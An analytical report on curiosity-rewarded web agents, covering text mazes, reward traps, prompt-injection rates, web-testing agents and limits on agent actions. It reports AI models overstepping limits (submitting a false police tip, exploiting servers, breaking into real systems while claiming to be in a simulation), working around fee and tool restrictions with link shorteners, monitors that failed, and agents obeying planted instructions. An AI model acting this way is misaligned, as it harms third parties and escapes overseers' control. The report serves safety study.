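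An agent may learn something true from a maze, depending on the maze and on what the agent already knows. If Cloudflare's method works as described, Labyrinth pages contain real facts, so a poorly informed agent could learn some science from them. An agent whose model already contains the same information as the model that wrote the pages would learn almost nothing. In a Nepenthes maze, an agent could learn which words tend to follow each other in the *Iliad*, but it would learn little about Troy.

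Poison Fountain is worse, because its errors look like facts. Zhang's group checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one defect in 68%. Of the text documents, 42% stated a fabricated fact. Each confirmed error appeared only once across 2,000 documents, so memorising one would not help an agent predict the next page. A one-step learning-progress reward tests the model on the page it has just trained on, so it would still reward the agent for memorising the error.

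An agent built on a language model couldn't rely on that model to spot the errors either. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions the human checkers had followed, the best reached an agreement score of 0.57 with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

### Ways out

Crawlers mostly escape these sites because someone has set a limit. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine it found 4.37 new addresses per request and still had 5,053 waiting when it reached their cap of 1,500 requests. Archive-It, a web-archiving service, uses time limits and data budgets, and advises users to check the waiting addresses for suspicious patterns and write rules to exclude them.

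A depth limit stops the crawler after a set number of links from its starting point. This limits how many pages the crawler can waste time on, but the number can still be large. If each page in a maze led to an average of 4.37 new ones, a crawler with a limit of four links could still open about 470 pages. At 600 bits of surprisal per page, a curious agent would get about 280,000 bits from them. The same limit would keep the agent from reaching pages more than four links deep in a genuine archive.

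Duplicate detection works much better against accidental traps than against generated text. Of the 511 Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl, 495 were distinct. Another maze, built by a blogger, reused a small stock of text, and only 55 of its 179 stored pages were distinct. AI Labyrinth may have a similar weakness, since Cloudflare writes a finite stock of pages for it in advance. Nobody has published the size of that stock.

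Page-quality filters are also easy to get past. Zhang's group rebuilt the blogger's maze and ran its pages through the filters used to build FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. The filters accepted 92% of the nonsense pages when paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16% when they didn't.

Understanding the text may not be enough to escape either. In *WebMaze*, Zeng, Luo and Li (2026) tested three language-model agents that search websites for security flaws. They added decoy pages that imitated each site, and on average 93% of the distinct pages the agents requested were decoys. That share partly reflects the number of decoys, which outnumbered real pages by between 1.5 and 8.1 to one, so an agent choosing pages at random would have landed on decoys 60% to 89% of the time. But telling the agents about the decoys and instructing them to explore only the real site lowered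 the share by at most 3.3 percentage points. The researchers limited each run to 20 minutes or 100 rounds.

Time limits, depth limits, exclusion rules and obedience to robots.txt come from outside the reward, but a curiosity reward can also make an agent leave some endless sites. Prediction error is enough to make it leave a calendar or 922 copies of the same code. To leave a maze of fresh nonsense, the agent needs a reward for something like learning progress, and even then it leaves only after the few hundred pages it needs to learn the word table.

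The owner of a maze could also change the source text. Each new text would give an agent rewarded for learning progress another table to learn, worth up to 1,400 bits in the example. Something similar already happens with Poison Fountain, whose developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

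## A game agent drawn to danger, and the pull of extreme or planted content

A maze of generated text mostly wastes an agent's time. A more worrying result comes from a well-known game experiment, in which an agent given a curiosity reward kept returning to objects that could kill it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported this behavior and introduced the novelty bonus tested in the grid and noisy-TV experiments above.

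### Copying a random network

Random network distillation used two neural networks, each of which turned an observation into a list of numbers. The designers gave the first network, the target, random weights and never changed them. They trained the second, the predictor, on whatever the agent saw, so that its numbers came closer to the target's. The bonus was the copying error:

bonus = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

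The predictor copies the target's meaningless numbers well for the kinds of frame it has often trained on, and badly for other kinds. Burda's group checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the mixture included more examples of it. The copying error therefore works as a rough visit count, even in a game where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same frame twice.

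Burda and colleagues gave four reasons why a network's prediction can be wrong:

- It has trained on too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The input lacks necessary information, or the model is too simple.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

An exploration bonus should measure only the lack of examples. The error in predicting the next frame also reflects random outcomes, missing information and an over-simple model, and the random outcomes keep an agent in front of a television in a maze. The copying task has no random outcomes, because the target always gives the same numbers for the same frame. It also avoids the other two problems, because the predictor receives the same frame as the target and can be large enough to copy it. Noise can still produce new frames, which is probably why the image-based version did so badly in the grid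 test.

### Skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground temple full of deadly obstacles, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents rewarded only with the novelty bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents that also received the game's own reward averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

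Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, a jungle game. They suggested that dangerous states might be rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach.

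As a rough illustration, suppose the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has seen a situation. A safe ledge seen 10,000 times gives a bonus of 0.01, and a jump over the skull seen 100 times gives 0.1. The agent would have to see the jump another 9,900 times before the difference disappeared.

Still, the bonus should fade as an interaction becomes repetitive, and the paper says elsewhere that the agent then has no incentive to continue. Two details of the design may have kept the agent playing with the skull, though nobody tested either. First, the group divided the bonus by a running measure of how much total bonus the agent was collecting. As everything became familiar, that measure would shrink too, so the least familiar situation could still earn a sizeable bonus. Second, a game over ended future game rewards but not future bonuses, so an agent that expected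 no more game rewards would lose little by dying except the time needed to get back.

The evidence comes from watching agents play, without a count of how often they did this. A plot of the bonus over one episode gives some support. The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it picked up an object or got past a difficult obstacle. It was high for rare events in general, some of which were dangerous.

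Where the agent went depended on its curiosity reward. The copying error, a novelty bonus, led it to hazards. When the group replaced this with the error in predicting the next frame's features, the agent averaged only 400 points and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not predict which room it would see next and kept earning reward there.

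### Death as one more transition

In their study of 54 games and simulations, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game for the learning algorithm, because it can reveal what the game rewards. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a fixed reward for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, they wrote, death is "just another transition", which the agent avoids only if it is boring.

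Dying in *Breakout* gives the agent little curiosity reward, because a new game starts with the intact wall, which the agent has seen many times. A long game leaves a complicated pattern of broken bricks that is harder to predict.

The random-network paper also argued that curiosity reward should continue after a game over. Its example is a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over reduced all her future curiosity reward to zero, she might be too cautious to try, even though failing would only mean replaying the start. In the experiments, agents trained only on the curiosity bonus explored more rooms when the reward continued past a game over, and one run reached 21 rooms.

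This gives designers a practical reason to make an exploring agent indifferent to death, which is harmless in a simulator. But the argument depends on Alice being able to play again, and the web does not reset, so the same choice would be much harder to defend there.

### Would a curious agent seek out extreme pages?

Shocking web pages might attract an agent as the skull does, but this is an inference from the game. The agent rarely experiences the skull because it is hard to survive, whereas a violent video or a conspiracy forum may be one click away. The comparison holds only if the agent has also seen little of such content.

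Suppose an agent sorts web pages into ten kinds and always opens the kind with the highest novelty bonus, which is the kind it has seen least. One kind, extreme material, makes up 1 page in 1,000. After 10,000 pages, the agent would have opened about 1,000 of each kind. An agent choosing pages at random would have opened about 10 extreme ones, so the novelty agent would see about 100 times as many extreme pages.

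By then, the bonus for an extreme page would have fallen from 1 to about 0.03, the same as for every other kind. To get a larger bonus, the agent would have to find a kind of page it had not seen. That could be something more extreme, which would look like escalation to a person watching, but it could equally be medieval tax records. The web has a lot of obscure, harmless material, so a novelty bonus alone gives no reason to expect the agent to keep moving towards more shocking pages. It could still do so if extreme sites mostly link to more extreme ones.

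Prediction error could pull an agent less strongly toward extreme content. Random network distillation started from the observation that neural networks make smaller errors on examples like those they trained on. A world model built from a language model has probably trained on plenty of hate speech, conspiracy theories and violent fiction, much of which repeats stock phrases. Its error on the first such page the agent visits might be no higher than on a recipe, and much lower than on a list of serial numbers. If the developers had filtered extreme material out of the training text, the reward for it would start higher, then fall as the world model learned to predict it.

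Pretraining would not weaken a random-network bonus in the same way. Unless the designer also trained the predictor on web text, every kind of page would be new to it at first, whatever the language model had already read. These predictions follow from the formulas, but no experiment seems to have tested them on a browsing agent.

### False news as a test of novelty

The evidence about people is better. The best-known study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), followed about 126,000 chains of retweets by about 3 million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Each chain carried a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for features of the account that posted them, such as its age and number of followers. True stories took about six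 times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

The researchers then tested whether the false stories were more novel. They chose about 5,000 users who had spread rumours and sampled some 25,000 tweets that had reached those users in the 60 days before they retweeted one. A statistical model described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They compared each rumour's mixture with those of the earlier tweets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and two other measures. False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures, and replies to them contained more words expressing surprise and disgust.

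For a curious agent, the novelty result matters more than the retweet result. If the agent had recently read pages similar to these users' feeds, and its bonus depended on a page's mix of topics, false stories would earn it more on average than true ones. But distance between topics is a different measure from error in predicting words. An agent with the topic-based bonus would get the same reward for "The mayor has resigned" and "The mayor has not resigned", because both cover the same topics.

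Later studies support parts of the finding about spread. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the same data and found that false stories travelled in deeper and broader chains almost entirely because their chains were larger. False news is still more infectious, but this suggests that it spreads in much the same way as true news. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) found that falsehood was still associated with more retweets after controlling for chain size. In Chile, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content took 2 hours to reach a size that true content reached in 6.

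The result reverses when volunteers choose which posts to check. According to *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), posts that users of Twitter's fact-checking programme judged misleading received about 37% fewer retweets than posts they judged not misleading. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found a difference in the same direction. Volunteers tend to check posts from influential accounts, which may explain part of the difference, but the later study still found it after controlling for influence. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that misleading posts spread more if they were believable and less if people considered them harmful. That doesn't fit the simple view that the most extreme material spreads best.

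Whether novelty causes people to share is even less clear, and Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that it does. Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*. In one, they gave participants invented evidence that risk-takers make better, or worse, firefighters. The participants then read two more pieces of information and decided which to pass on to a newspaper editor. They passed on more of the information that agreed with what they had just learned, although they found it less surprising. Whether the information was new or repeated made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against an effect of novelty, because the participants seem not to have noticed which items were new. But *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* found that people shared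 repeated statements more than new ones, and true statements more than false ones.

People are a poor model for an agent with a curiosity reward, because they often share what confirms their beliefs, and such an agent would earn least from content that confirmed its predictions. Their choices could still affect it indirectly. If it read a feed ranked by popularity, it would mostly see what people had chosen to share, before its own reward had any effect.

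### Pages written for the reward

A writer who wants to attract a curious agent may be able to look up the formula for the agent's reward, instead of guessing what will be interesting, as they must with human readers. The reward depends on the agent's model and on the page, which the writer controls completely. If the agent's world model is a language model that anyone can download, the writer can also estimate the reward in advance.

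The effort needed to hold an agent with planted content depends on what the agent is rewarded for. Random text is enough if the reward is prediction error, and a novelty bonus requires only pages that differ from what the agent has already seen. If the reward is learning progress, the writer must keep supplying new patterns, which the owner of a text maze could do by changing the source text.

The agent gets the reward from bait only after opening the page, so the writer needs links that the agent is likely to follow. The writer also needs enough pages for the learning algorithm to associate the site with high reward, so a single obscure bait page would have very little effect.

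Bait can keep an agent on a site, where hidden instructions can then direct its actions. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a language model will read. It can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the page's text in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. An agent without a language model would not follow the instructions, but whoever planted them could still influence it by making surprising pages appear only after certain actions.

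In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) classify this kind of hostile content by what it targets: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interaction of many agents, or the human supervisor. They include corrupted reward signals among the traps for learning. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* also mentions interactions designed to alter an agent's policy. A curiosity reward would be an easy target for both kinds of trap, since an attacker could change it just by changing the page.

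### How often agents meet planted instructions, and obey them

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss instructions with unusual wording. An agent that opened pages at random would still seldom meet one, but this low rate may not apply to an agent that follows bait, because it does not choose pages at random.

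The team confirmed 15,387 instructions in Common Crawl and through two other search services. Most were not attempts to take control of an agent. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. More than half of the total were meant to make AI systems produce useless output, about 4,100 to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. However, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

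Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials with 13 language models. The models obeyed in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when they received it in a form that preserved its structure. These are low rates for a single page, but bait could keep an agent reading for a long time. If every page on a site carried an instruction and each page were an independent trial, the chance of obeying at least once would be:

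| Chance of obeying per page | After 10 pages | After 100 pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| 8% | 57% | more than 99.9% |

The real figures would probably be lower, because a model that ignores an instruction once is likely to ignore it again.

Instructions that researchers design to persuade agents work much more often. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested web agents built on six leading models of the time on everyday tasks, such as managing email. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that injected text diverted the agents in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or context often doubled the success rate. Success rates also depend on whether partial control of the agent counts. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple injections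 partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often.

The damage depends on what the agent can reach. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI-controlled browsers in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, a page with injected instructions could get the agent to read data from other websites. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data.

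The agents in Korgul's tests had a task, so an instruction to do something else was at least visibly out of place. An agent with only a curiosity reward would have no task to compare the instruction with. Obeying a strange instruction might also lead to a page that the agent had never seen or could not predict. If so, the agent would be rewarded for obeying, and training would make it more likely to follow such instructions again. No published experiment appears to have tested a curiosity-only agent with planted instructions.

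## Curiosity-driven agents that click through websites

An agent that only reads pages can waste its time or absorb planted text, but one that also clicks, types and submits forms can do much more harm. Software testers have built agents that do all of this for a curiosity reward, because a program that tries everything on a website tends to find its faults.

The best-documented example is WebExplor, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Automatic Web Testing Using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They believed it was the first tool to test whole websites with reinforcement learning. WebExplor looks for failures, such as script errors in the browser and error codes from the server, but its reward depends only on how often the agent has taken a step before. The idea is that the agent will find more faults if it reaches more of the site.

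### When is a page new?

To count visits, an agent needs a rule for deciding when two pages are the same. Comparing screenshots is unreliable because an animation can change the image without changing the page's function. Comparing the pages' code has the same problem, since the code changes whenever somebody adds a row to a table, for example.

WebExplor treats two pages as one state if they have the same address and their HTML tags are more than 80% similar. Tags are the labels in a page's code that mark elements such as headings, links and buttons. The usual form of this similarity measure is twice the number of matching tags divided by the total number of tags on both pages.

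Suppose a page has 100 tags and a new comment adds 10. The similarity is 200/210, or 95%, so the agent treats it as the same state. A page that grows as the agent scrolls must gain 50% more tags each time before it counts as a new state. Scrolling from 100 tags to 10,000 would therefore produce only about a dozen states, and an endless feed at a single address would soon stop yielding rewards.

A different address always counts as a new state, even if the content is the same. Zheng and colleagues expected this to reduce performance only slightly. That may be true for the applications they tested, but such an agent would spend a long time on the online shop with 100,000 addresses for the same clothes.

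### The reward and the choice of clicks

WebExplor's reward is a novelty bonus:

reward = 1 / √N

Here N is the number of times the agent has gone from one particular page, by one particular action, to one particular next page.

Because N depends on where the click leads, random links still have some appeal. The hundredth click on Archive earns 0.10. Each of Shuffle's eight pages has its own count, so its hundredth click earns about 0.28. But both rewards keep falling towards zero, unlike the surprisal reward for Shuffle.

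The agent also needs to value clicks that earn little themselves but lead somewhere new. It does this with Q-learning, which stores a value for every action on every page and updates it after each step:

value = reward + 0.95 × highest value of any action on the next page

One of the test sites, PetClinic, is a demonstration site for a veterinary practice. Its form for recording a visit is five clicks from the home page. If the last click earns a reward of 1 and the earlier ones no longer earn any, the first click still has a value of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Each update passes the value back by only one page, so the agent may need several trips to learn this.

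WebExplor picks actions partly at random, favouring those with higher values. This randomness makes long sequences hard to complete. An agent that makes the right click 90% of the time completes a five-click sequence only 59% of the time.

The program keeps a map of every step it has taken. If it finds no new state for two minutes, it picks the step with the highest reward on the map, which is the one it has taken least often, and replays the shortest known route there. In a comparison, the version with the map found more failures, found them sooner and varied less between runs.

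On the open web, the map could make some traps worse, though nobody has tested this. After clicking through an endless calendar, the agent would have taken the step to each month only once, so the map could send it straight back to the calendar.

### What WebExplor found

Zheng's group ran each tool for 30 minutes on six open-source web applications and repeated every run 15 times. They measured how many branches of the pages' JavaScript code the tools executed:

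| Tool | Average code coverage | Average number of distinct failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebExplor | 59.8% | 6.5 |
| DIG, automatic site map | 53.2% | 2.0 |
| SubWeb, automatic site map | 53.0% | 2.0 |
| DIG, manual site map | 50.4% | 2.6 |
| SubWeb, manual site map | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| Random actions | 29.5% | 1.4 |
| Crawljax, a crawler | 20.1% | 1.2 |

DIG and SubWeb start with a model of the site's pages and links, while WebExplor has to discover them for itself. They covered more code than WebExplor on two of the six applications. One of those two needed a time in an unusual format, and people had adjusted the site models to supply it.

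WebExplor's lead over other tools is much larger in failures found than in code covered. Zheng and colleagues found in the logs that WebExplor often caused server errors by performing steps in an order the site did not allow. A tool can execute all the code for two steps without ever trying them in the wrong order.

The team also ran WebExplor on the live web, testing the 50 most popular web applications in the world, and recorded 3,466 failures, including 147 server errors. They ran no rival tool on these sites, so the total doesn't show how much the curiosity reward contributed. The program blocked links to other domains, so the agent could not move from site to site. The paper describes no similar rule against submitting forms, which WebExplor fills with random values.

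On a commercial platform with more than a million lines of code, WebExplor found 12 failures that the developers confirmed and fixed. In one, using a hard-to-reach online editor made the server expose its folder structure, which an attacker could have exploited.

### Exploring with a language model

Unlike WebExplor, newer agents can read a button's label and guess what will happen when they click it. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) introduced UIExplore-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much of a website an agent discovers in 2,000 actions. The website is an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for storing and managing program code.

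The score counts the distinct functions an agent has seen. All links to projects count as one function, so finding more of them does not raise the score. Nica and colleagues report the score as a percentage of the average score of three people who each explored the site for an hour.

Their own agent, UIExplore-AlGo, follows a search procedure and does not learn from a reward. The language model GPT-4o describes the current page, suggests actions such as creating a project, and predicts the page that each would open. The program then calculates:

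novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest page already seen

It makes a similar calculation for the action itself. From the most novel actions, it chooses the one that GPT-4o ranks as most likely to open up new parts of the site, and a second model carries it out. The agent therefore looks for pages it expects to be new but, unlike an agent with a prediction-error reward, gets no extra reward for predicting them wrongly.

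The group tested three versions of the site. The table shows the scores for agents that could read the page's code:

| Agent | Site full of projects | Projects deleted | Projects and users deleted, logged out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| Following links, nearest first | 90% | 31% | 6% |
| Random clicks on usable elements | 71% | 25% | 5% |
| Following links, deepest first | 16% | 21% | 2% |

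On the full site, following links worked best. On the empty site, the agent could reach almost nothing until it had created an account and a project. The deepest-first agent did badly everywhere because it got stuck in GitLab's large help section, much as a crawler gets stuck in a text maze, although the help pages were real.

These results come from single runs and can vary a lot. In one of three runs on the second version of the site using only screenshots, UIExplore-AlGo did no better than an agent clicking randomly. It had failed to finish creating a project, and its preference for novelty then made it less likely to try again.

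Nica and colleagues rejected an earlier measure of exploration, which counts distinct page structures, because an agent could make all of GitLab count as new just by changing the colour theme. Changing the theme alters the code near the top of every page. On the live web, switching the language or currency might have the same effect.

### Training with a world-model reward

ScreenExplorer, the desktop agent that got stuck on news items and video sites, does learn from a curiosity reward. Niu and colleagues gave it a reward with nine terms:

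reward = format × (immediate change + later variety + world-model error + description match)

The format term is 1 for a valid command and 0 otherwise, so an invalid command earns nothing. The agent receives each of the next three terms twice, once for the image and once for the text. Description match has two parts, one for the whole screen and one for the item the agent clicked.

Niu's group measured the average difference between 200 screens from each model, on a scale where 0 means identical. Training raised the original model's score from 0.21 to 0.51, and a fresh copy trained on selected records of its exploration reached 0.53. The best rival scored 0.45, and OpenAI's computer-use agent scored 0.35. Training also raised the share of valid commands from 62% to 99%.

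The world-model term seems to have mattered most at the start. Without it, the model struggled to produce valid commands. Niu and colleagues found that the term made rewards differ more between attempts, which helped the learning algorithm tell better actions from worse ones.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the measure closely resembles the reward. They show that the agent learned to bring up varied screens, but they provide little evidence about whether it learned how websites work.

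The learning algorithm could also weaken boredom, because it subtracts the average reward in a batch of actions from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Halving every reward therefore leaves the results unchanged. An agent that was nearly bored with everything could still get a strong push towards whatever surprised it most, like the game agent whose shrinking bonus was rescaled. Again, this follows from the formula, but the experiment did not test it.

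### From a test copy to a live site

Nica's group ran the agent on a test copy of GitLab that they could reset between runs, so clicking everything did almost no lasting harm, even if the agent deleted a project. They told GPT-4o to include every type of button, even those whose purpose it didn't know, and to prefer larger actions such as submitting a registration form. These are good instructions for mapping an unfamiliar program.

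These agents would be reckless on a live site, where an order may be real, a message may reach a person, and a deleted file may belong to somebody. Zheng and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the problem when they point out that an agent can delete an item from a table only after adding one, so adding an item opens up new steps to explore. WebExplor would reward the deletion because it was new, regardless of who owned the item.

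### A false tip to the police

Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when capable agents act on live sites. These agents had tasks and no curiosity reward. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four types of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
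- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description.

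The Philadelphia police said the July 18 tip was flagged as spam and did not lead to an investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic's instructions to the model ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and entering personal data, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. WebWorld gave its exploring agent a similar list of forbidden actions that did include forms. That ban would probably have prevented the tip, if the model had obeyed it. It is hard to write a list that covers every harmful action on a random web page.

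This is the published incident closest to curious browsing. The model landed on random pages and had to find something to do there, and no user needed the result.

Most of the cases in the report had a different cause, which Anthropic calls persistence, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). The model can't finish its task as instructed and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer limits on targets, actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

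### Mistaking the real web for a test

An earlier Anthropic assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete practice exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on.

Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. Researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was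 unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws the same conclusion about a similar incident at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access in its tests, so a configuration error is not always to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

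These results weaken one defence of training curious agents on test copies, that a capable agent would notice when it had moved to the live web and act more carefully. It might notice, but it could also explain the evidence away. An agent like WebExplor could not notice, because its counts work the same way on a test copy and on the live web.

### What a curiosity reward might add

No published experiment has added a curiosity reward to such agents on live forms, so its effects can only be inferred. The formulas suggest that it would change which forms an agent submits and how many.

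With WebExplor's reward, an agent earns about 5 in total for submitting the same form ten times, if the same confirmation page appears each time, and 10 for submitting ten different forms once each. It would therefore tend to send one false tip to each of many police departments rather than many tips to one department.

Whether and how fast the reward fades also depends on the confirmation page. Many sites put an order or case number in the page's URL. WebExplor would treat each such page as a new state, so the hundredth purchase would earn as much reward as the first. A reward based on the page's text would fade faster, because the confirmations would be nearly identical. A prediction-error reward would shrink as most of the page soon became predictable, but an unpredictable case number would keep it slightly above zero.

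A curiosity reward could also give an agent a reason to get past restrictions. The models in Anthropic's October report worked around a fee or a blocked tool when it stood in the way of their task. Any locked page would be new to a curious agent, so every one could be worth trying to open. But a curious agent can usually find something new elsewhere, while an agent with a task may have no other way to finish it. The curious agent might therefore have less incentive to get past any single restriction, but it would have that incentive at many more of them.

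The link between curiosity and biased reasoning is more speculative. Rewarding a language-model agent for surprising outcomes might also strengthen whatever reasoning led it to click, including excuses. However, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during its own training, and it could not identify a single cause of such reasoning.

### Limits on what the agent can do

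The reward formulas don't distinguish between opening a page and buying something, so the designer has to restrict the agent's actions separately. The safest option is to let the agent browse only an archived copy of the web with no connection to the live internet, where it can't send a tip, place an order or overload a live server.

An archive would also remove some of the traps. A news page would show the same headlines on every visit, so the agent could learn to predict them. A text maze would end where the archiving crawler stopped. Planted instructions would remain, but they could do less damage.

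In a saved copy of the web, an agent can learn only from what the crawler captured. Searches, forms and accounts mostly won't work, and the agent can't discover how a site would respond to anything new. A designer can simulate the missing parts, but the agent may then learn something false. UIExplore-Bench sends every external link and file upload to a boundary page with an instruction to treat the action as successful. An agent that followed that instruction would learn that uploads always work.

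A refusal page is the same every time, so both prediction-error and visit-count rewards soon fade, and a curious agent gains little by returning to the boundary. Designers should probably keep these pages as dull as possible, because varied error messages would reward the agent for further attempts.

Read-only browsing lets the agent visit live websites but blocks actions that submit information. It would have stopped the false tip, and it prevents most purchases and deletions. It doesn't prevent heavy traffic, and on some sites, following an ordinary link can unsubscribe a user or delete an item. The agent could also send information by including it in the address of a page it requests. Claude's use of link shorteners suggests that a filter must check both the address the agent requests and the link's final destination.

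The GitLab results give a rough idea of how much an agent misses when it is limited to read-only browsing. The nearest-first agent, which only followed links, found 90% of the functions on the full site, compared with 80% for UIExplore-AlGo, but only 6% on the empty site, compared with 76%. Most of the open web is already full of content, so a read-only agent would still learn most of what pages contain, but it would miss most of how web services work.

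With the third option, the agent can fill in a form but needs approval to submit it. The agent can still make harmless submissions, but reviewing them takes time. Suppose one action in 20 is a submission and each review takes 30 seconds. A person would need 50 minutes to review a run of 2,000 actions, and more than 400 hours for a training run of a million. Human approval is therefore practical for a short exploration but hardly for training.

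Automatic reviewers are faster but miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers it uses to block such actions in some products would have stopped two of its three main incidents, while its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A reviewer should therefore check what the agent is about to send and where, without relying on the agent's explanation.

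The reviewer's decisions can also become a source of reward. If a reviewer approves half of the requests in a way the agent can't predict, each answer gives 1 bit of surprisal on average, however long the agent has been learning. If the reviewer approves 5%, the average is still about 0.29 bits. The designer can avoid this by leaving the reviewer's decision out of the observations used to compute the reward.

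## Getting surprises out of other systems and people

A curious agent gets rewarded for making requests if it can't predict how the reviewer will respond. The same could happen with anyone else who reacts to the agent. Its own behaviour may make these people more or less predictable, so it could create novelty instead of looking for it.

Burda and colleagues saw something like this when they let curious agents control both paddles in Pong, with no reward for scoring. The rallies grew longer during training. Eventually they lasted so long that the emulator running the game began changing the colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' moves, after which the policy broke down.

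The agents reached the emulator's limit by playing long rallies. The random colours that followed produce prediction error, but nobody tested whether the agents would have returned for them, so the experiment doesn't show that they broke the game to get more reward. Long rallies were probably rewarding in themselves, because a missed ball restarts play from a familiar position. The rallies also depended on both players, since either could have ended one by missing.

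### When provoking gives more reward than reading

A fully trained agent's average surprisal reward is the entropy of what comes back, so if two actions take equally long and leave it with the same options, it prefers the one whose result has higher entropy. This holds whether the agent finds the randomness or causes it, as it could by switching the television in the maze. It may not need other systems or people, since it could encrypt data and decode it later.

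Suppose an agent's world model sorts forum replies into 64 kinds and initially assigns them equal probability, so every reply gives 6 bits of surprisal. In threads the agent only reads, four kinds of reply occur, all equally often. When the agent posts something provocative, 32 kinds occur, again equally often. Once the model has learned these frequencies, each reply gives 2 bits of surprisal in threads the agent only reads and 5 bits after a provocative post.

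Posting also takes an action, which yields no bits if the confirmation page is predictable. If a post draws ten replies, the agent gets 50 bits from 11 actions, or about 4.5 bits per action. Even a post that draws one reply yields 2.5 bits per action, still more than reading.

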